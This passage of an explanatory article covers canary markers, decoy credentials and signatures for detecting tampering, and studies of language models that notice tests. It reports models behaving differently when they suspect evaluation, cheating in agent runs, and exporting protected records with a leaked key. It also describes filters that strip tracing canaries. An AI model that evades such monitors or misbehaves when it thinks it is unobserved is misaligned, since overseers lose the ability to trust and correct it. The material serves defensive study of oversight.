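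An invented penicillin allergy, for example, could lead the next doctor to choose a less suitable antibiotic. Another model that reads the record may also build on the allergy. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* cites a finding that models gave detailed responses to fabricated clinical information in up to 82 per cent of cases. If a model attributes a rash to the allergy, that explanation will remain after the planted sentence is deleted.

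Planted text can also distort what a summary says about real people. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect in the book summaries for *FABLES*, where some models confused characters with names from the author's biography or the dedications at the back.

Even careful removal misses some planted facts when there are many records. If a hospital plants one fact in each of 10,000 records and removes 99.9 per cent of them, ten patients still have a false entry. It is safer to test the summariser on mock consultations, as Asgari and colleagues did, and to check live summaries against real facts in the record.

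Legal records carry a different risk. Suppose a customer whose contract guarantees a level of service obtains the planted copy of the engineer's log in a dispute, and claims compensation for the ten long outages it lists, none of which happened. The company would have to prove that part of its own record is invented, and the customer's lawyer could ask what else in it is false. Inserting a false entry in a witness statement or an audited account may itself be illegal, whatever the purpose.

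To prepare for such a dispute, the engineer can have the hashes of the clean log and of her list of planted entries timestamped before she runs the summariser. She should delete the planted copy as soon as she has checked the page. If the company's retention rules forbid that, she should mark each of the ten entries as invented so that anyone who opens the file later can see which outages were real.

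## How well do these checks hold up against someone who knows about them?

Most of the detection rates so far are for a tamperer who doesn't know the log contains planted markers. A person or model that does know can look for them before editing the page. A check can fail in four ways: someone recognises the marker, ordinary rewriting destroys it, the output keeps the marker while the rest of the text changes, or the secret behind it leaks.

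### Which checks each weakness affects

Every check that has to blend in, such as planted outages, decoy keys and instructions in white text, is weaker once a tamperer can recognize it. A tamperer who knows which outages are invented can leave them on the page and delete real ones. Hashes and signatures don't have to be hidden. The engineer can announce that she signs every page, and a tamperer still can't sign an altered one without her key.

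Ordinary rewriting destroys markers that consist of exact characters, such as invisible identifiers and random codes, even if nobody means any harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reference code can be lost when an agent transcribes speech, strips the formatting from a web page or compacts its history before a model reads the text. The loss causes a false alarm if the engineer required the code to appear, and hides the problem if the code was a forbidden marker. Planted facts are safer because the engineer looks for them by meaning.

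If a check covers only part of a text or of an agent's behaviour, the rest can change while the marker stays intact. Planted outages, a fixed phrase at the top of a note, and decoys that an agent doesn't need all have this weakness. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, placed decoys in a small test system that also leaked a real key. In both sessions with decoys, a model ignored them, used the real key and exported the protected records in six requests. It may not have recognised the decoys, since the real key already gave it what it needed. A hash of the whole page can detect a change anywhere on it, but only if the change is made after the engineer stores the hash.

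A leak affects every check that relies on a secret, including signatures, because anyone who copies the private key can sign a false page. Secrets can also leak more slowly, through training data. If the engineer's planted log ends up in a developer's training data, a later model may recognise any plants she reuses. Some decoys are public from the start. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an open-source detector that offers agents fake administrative tools and raises an alarm if they call one. The tools have five default names, so anyone who installs the detector should choose new ones.

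### How recognition uses up the plants

Suppose the tamperer spots a share r of the k plants and keeps those on the page. Only the other k(1 − r) can go missing, so the chance of catching him falls to

1 − (1 − f)^(k(1 − r)),

where f is again the share of bad news that he drops. The table uses ten plants and f = 0.2. The third column assumes that honest pages keep every plant and that one loss sets off the alarm. The last column assumes an ordinary omission rate of 5 per cent and an alarm at three losses.

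| Share recognised | Plants that still count | Caught, alarm at one loss | Caught, alarm at three losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 89% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 67% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 20% | 2% |

The earlier figures of 65 and 18 per cent for the same two levels of recognition were slightly lower because the number of recognised plants could vary by chance in that calculation. To get back to 89 per cent, the engineer would need 20 plants if the tamperer recognises half of them and 100 if he recognises nine in ten.

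The last column is worse for her. The three-loss alarm goes off on 1.2 per cent of honest pages, so at r = 0.9 it hardly distinguishes a tampered page from an honest one.

Using an average value of r can also overstate the chance of catching a tamperer. A tamperer with the equipment list recognises all ten plants, while one without it may recognise none. If he has the list half the time and otherwise recognises none, the average r is 0.5, which implies a 67 per cent chance of catching him. The actual chance is half of 89 per cent, or about 45 per cent.

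### How often models suspect a test

In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave an early sign that models can notice planted text. Researchers had planted a sentence about pizza toppings in a needle-in-a-haystack test, and the model seemed to detect that it was being tested, according to Anthropic's Alex Albert, as reported by VentureBeat. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report on the model, in which it suggested that somebody had inserted the sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". An invented outage among 190 real log entries should be harder to spot than a sentence about pizza among unrelated documents.

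Li and colleagues have since measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which kind each record was. They reported AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real record, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than that company's older ones. An earlier study, by Needham and colleagues in 2025, found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' tasks, but it used different records and questions, so the two studies don't show a trend.

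Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. However, models often suggest on their own that they may be in a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of six models by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of cases in a safety test, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of comparable cases from real use. The newer Claude models in Siren did so in 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios. A model's failure to mention a test isn't good evidence that it didn't notice one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish tests from real use by the models' internal activity, in all six models examined.

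Planted canaries that fool today's models may not fool later ones. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen within months from almost nothing to near the level of American models. OpenAI found that o3 and later models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capability training went on, so models may get better at recognizing these checks even if nobody trains them to.

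It is harder to predict what a model does once it suspects a test. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings. All six did so less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, and in 22.8 per cent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers cautioned that their test cases only approximately matched the real ones. A summariser could similarly mistake a planted outage in the engineer's log for an attack and drop it, which would give her a false alarm. If it guessed that she was checking for omissions, it might include every odd-looking entry and be less careful with the rest.

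Some models behave better when they believe they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a trial, which took only a couple of days, in which a line added to a task said that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed (from 57 to 53 per cent).

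Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states and connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Some evidence suggests that the effect can be small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did, and another in which noticing a test and acting on it were separate abilities.

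None of these studies tested whether a summariser could pick out invented outages, so they don't supply a value for r. How much information the reader has about the planted items may matter as much as how capable it is. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an automated attack tool that correctly identified decoy servers in 97 per cent of cases when its prompt described what to look for, and in 19 per cent without that description.

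### What it cost an agent to filter out markers

Chocron and colleagues measured how well markers survive when somebody tries to remove them. They wanted to trace harmful agents to their owners. The victim of a scam or a break-in sees what the agent does but not who runs it. The company that hosts the agent's model keeps logs linked to customer accounts, but doesn't know which session to look for. In their scheme, an authorised body such as a police force puts a canary in something the agent will read and notes the time. The company then searches its logs from around that time for the session containing the canary and identifies the account.

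The owner can put a filter between the outside world and the model. To test this, the researchers gave an agent with a 9-billion-parameter model 15 hacking exercises, in which it had to read web pages and recover a hidden string. The agent succeeded in 46 per cent of attempts without a filter, 27 per cent with a general filter that removed anything resembling a tracking code, and 9 per cent with a filter told to look for the canaries. The researchers had instructed both filters to preserve whatever the agent needed.

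The marker-hunting filter also missed many markers. Codes in filenames still reached the model 77 per cent of the time, and codes in visible text 70 per cent of the time, although each figure comes from only 30 to 40 placements.

The filter was a second copy of the same small model, so a more capable filter might remove more markers and do less damage. Chocron and colleagues don't consider exact codes secure against an adversary, because general rewriting can destroy even codes that nobody has identified.

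For such adversaries, they used canaries carried by meaning. In conversations, for example, they drew five writing habits at random from a list of 30 and rewrote messages to display them. Each habit is common, but the combination is unusual. A classifier looked for the five habits in each session and declared a match if it found enough of them. The table shows how often it recognised marked sessions and how often it wrongly matched unmarked ones. The researchers gave the "informed filter" the whole list, but not the five habits they had drawn, and it rewrote any text that showed a listed habit.

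| Material | Properties needed, out of 5 | No filter | General rephrasing | Informed filter | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Web pages held up best because they repeat their purpose in menus, headings and text. A false match rate of 10.6 per cent is far too high to justify action against anyone. Requiring all five properties reduced it to 2.0 per cent while still recognising 86.3 per cent of marked pages.

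In conversations, the check held up badly with five properties but much better with nine, when the informed filter lowered recognition only from 100 to 84.7 per cent. The filter also more than doubled the length of messages and lost 28 per cent of their names and 27 per cent of their numbers, which would hamper an agent that has to keep track of people and payments.

An owner who knows the list could instead discard every input that contains too many listed properties. Because those properties are ordinary, this would also discard a lot of unmarked material. In the settings the researchers chose to illustrate this, the agent would have lost 84 per cent of unmarked conversations, 46 per cent of web pages and 43 per cent of hacking sessions.

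The engineer's tamperer, by contrast, wants to keep the plants and remove real outages. Uncertainty still limits what he can safely delete. Suppose he suspects that all ten plants and 20 of the 30 real outages are plants, and leaves them all on the page. The plants won't reveal him, but he can delete at most ten real outages. Uncertainty doesn't protect entry 137, however, if he deletes it because he caused that failure himself, since he knows the entry is real.

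### Making markers harder to recognise

Changing the random values every month limits the damage from a leak, because last month's secret string or decoy key is useless this month. It does less to stop someone from recognizing what was planted. If the engineer invents new machine names every month, anyone with the equipment list can still spot the names that aren't on it.

She could instead copy real outages from past logs and change the dates. The machines would then be on the equipment list and the wording would come from real operators. *PHANTOM* (2026) similarly criticises standard tools for producing static decoy credentials and proposes ones that fit the organisation around them.

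Real material can still look staged. According to Infobae, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that models can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tool replies are inconsistent. A copied outage would be inconsistent if another entry showed the same machine working normally at that hour. The engineer would also have to be more careful about removing these plants, because an invented outage on a real machine looks true to anyone who finds it later.

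A decoy key's placement matters as well as its appearance. After the model in the first test ignored the decoys, Ghifiardi put a canary key where the real one had leaked and ran 60 sessions with a smaller model. That model exported the records in all 20 sessions with the real leak, in none of the 20 where the leak was simply closed, and in none of the 20 where the canary replaced the real key. Closing the leak was therefore enough to prevent the exports, but the canary also identified the intruder and got it cut off in 19 of 20 sessions.

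A well-placed decoy can also catch a legitimate agent. In a later trial, an agent that already had the correct key in its instructions used the canary key instead, and the system cut it off. Ghifiardi recommends treating such an alert as strong but not conclusive evidence and choosing a response that is easy to reverse, such as a 15-minute block. All these tests used small models and a single artificial target.

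### Combining checks and guarding the secrets

Combining checks helps most when the same knowledge doesn't defeat all of them. If the tamperer removes six of the 30 real outages and recognises nine of the ten plants, the plants reveal him about 20 per cent of the time. The spot check of ten real outages still catches him about 93 per cent of the time, because the engineer draws the sample only after hashing the page.

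If the two checks are independent, at least one catches him about 95 per cent of the time, almost always the spot check. A second batch of similar plants would add little, because he would probably recognise those too. But using both checks also produces more false alarms. With an ordinary omission rate of 5 per cent, a spot check of ten outages against an honestly written page finds at least one missing 40 per cent of the time, so the spot check needs an alarm threshold just as the plants do.

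The engineer also has to keep the list of plants away from the summariser. An agent with file access could find the list if she saved it on the log server, and she may reveal it herself by asking a model to check the page for each plant. She should run that check in a separate session, after the page is finished, with a service that doesn't train on her text or share memory between sessions. When she shows colleagues how the method works, she should use examples she will never plant again.

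### Which checks can be public

A signature scheme can be public in every detail as long as the private key stays secret. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows how it works. A leaked key is also easy to replace, while a widely known method can't be made secret again.

A phrase hidden in a paper works only if reviewers don't know or don't care that it is there, and ICML's organisers admitted that their version was easy to get around. Once the method is public, the test catches fewer offenders, but a match is as reliable as before.

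| Check | What has to stay secret | What changes when the method is public |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The private key | Nothing |
| Stored hash | Nothing, if the tamperer can't replace the stored value | Nothing |
| Spot check | The sample, until the page is hashed | Nothing |
| Planted facts | Which entries are invented | Tamperers look for them, so they must resemble real entries closely |
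| Canary credential | Which key is the decoy | Careful agents avoid every key they weren't given |
| Known-answer check | The string | Attackers can exploit a structural weakness without knowing the string |
| Hidden phrase | That the document contains an instruction | It catches mainly careless people |

Publicizing the use of canary credentials may even help. If an agent knows that any unfamiliar key might be a decoy, it has a reason to leave them all alone, which is what the engineer wants. She would get fewer alerts, but the real keys on the server would also be misused less.

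Planted facts can still work as a check when people know about them, as long as which facts were planted stays secret. Chocron and colleagues assumed an adversary who knew the full list of properties, the number drawn and the number needed for a match, and relied only on the secrecy of the draw. The engineer could tell her colleagues that every log contains ten invented outages without saying which ones, but she should first move those outages to real machines, since her colleagues could identify any on machines that don't exist.
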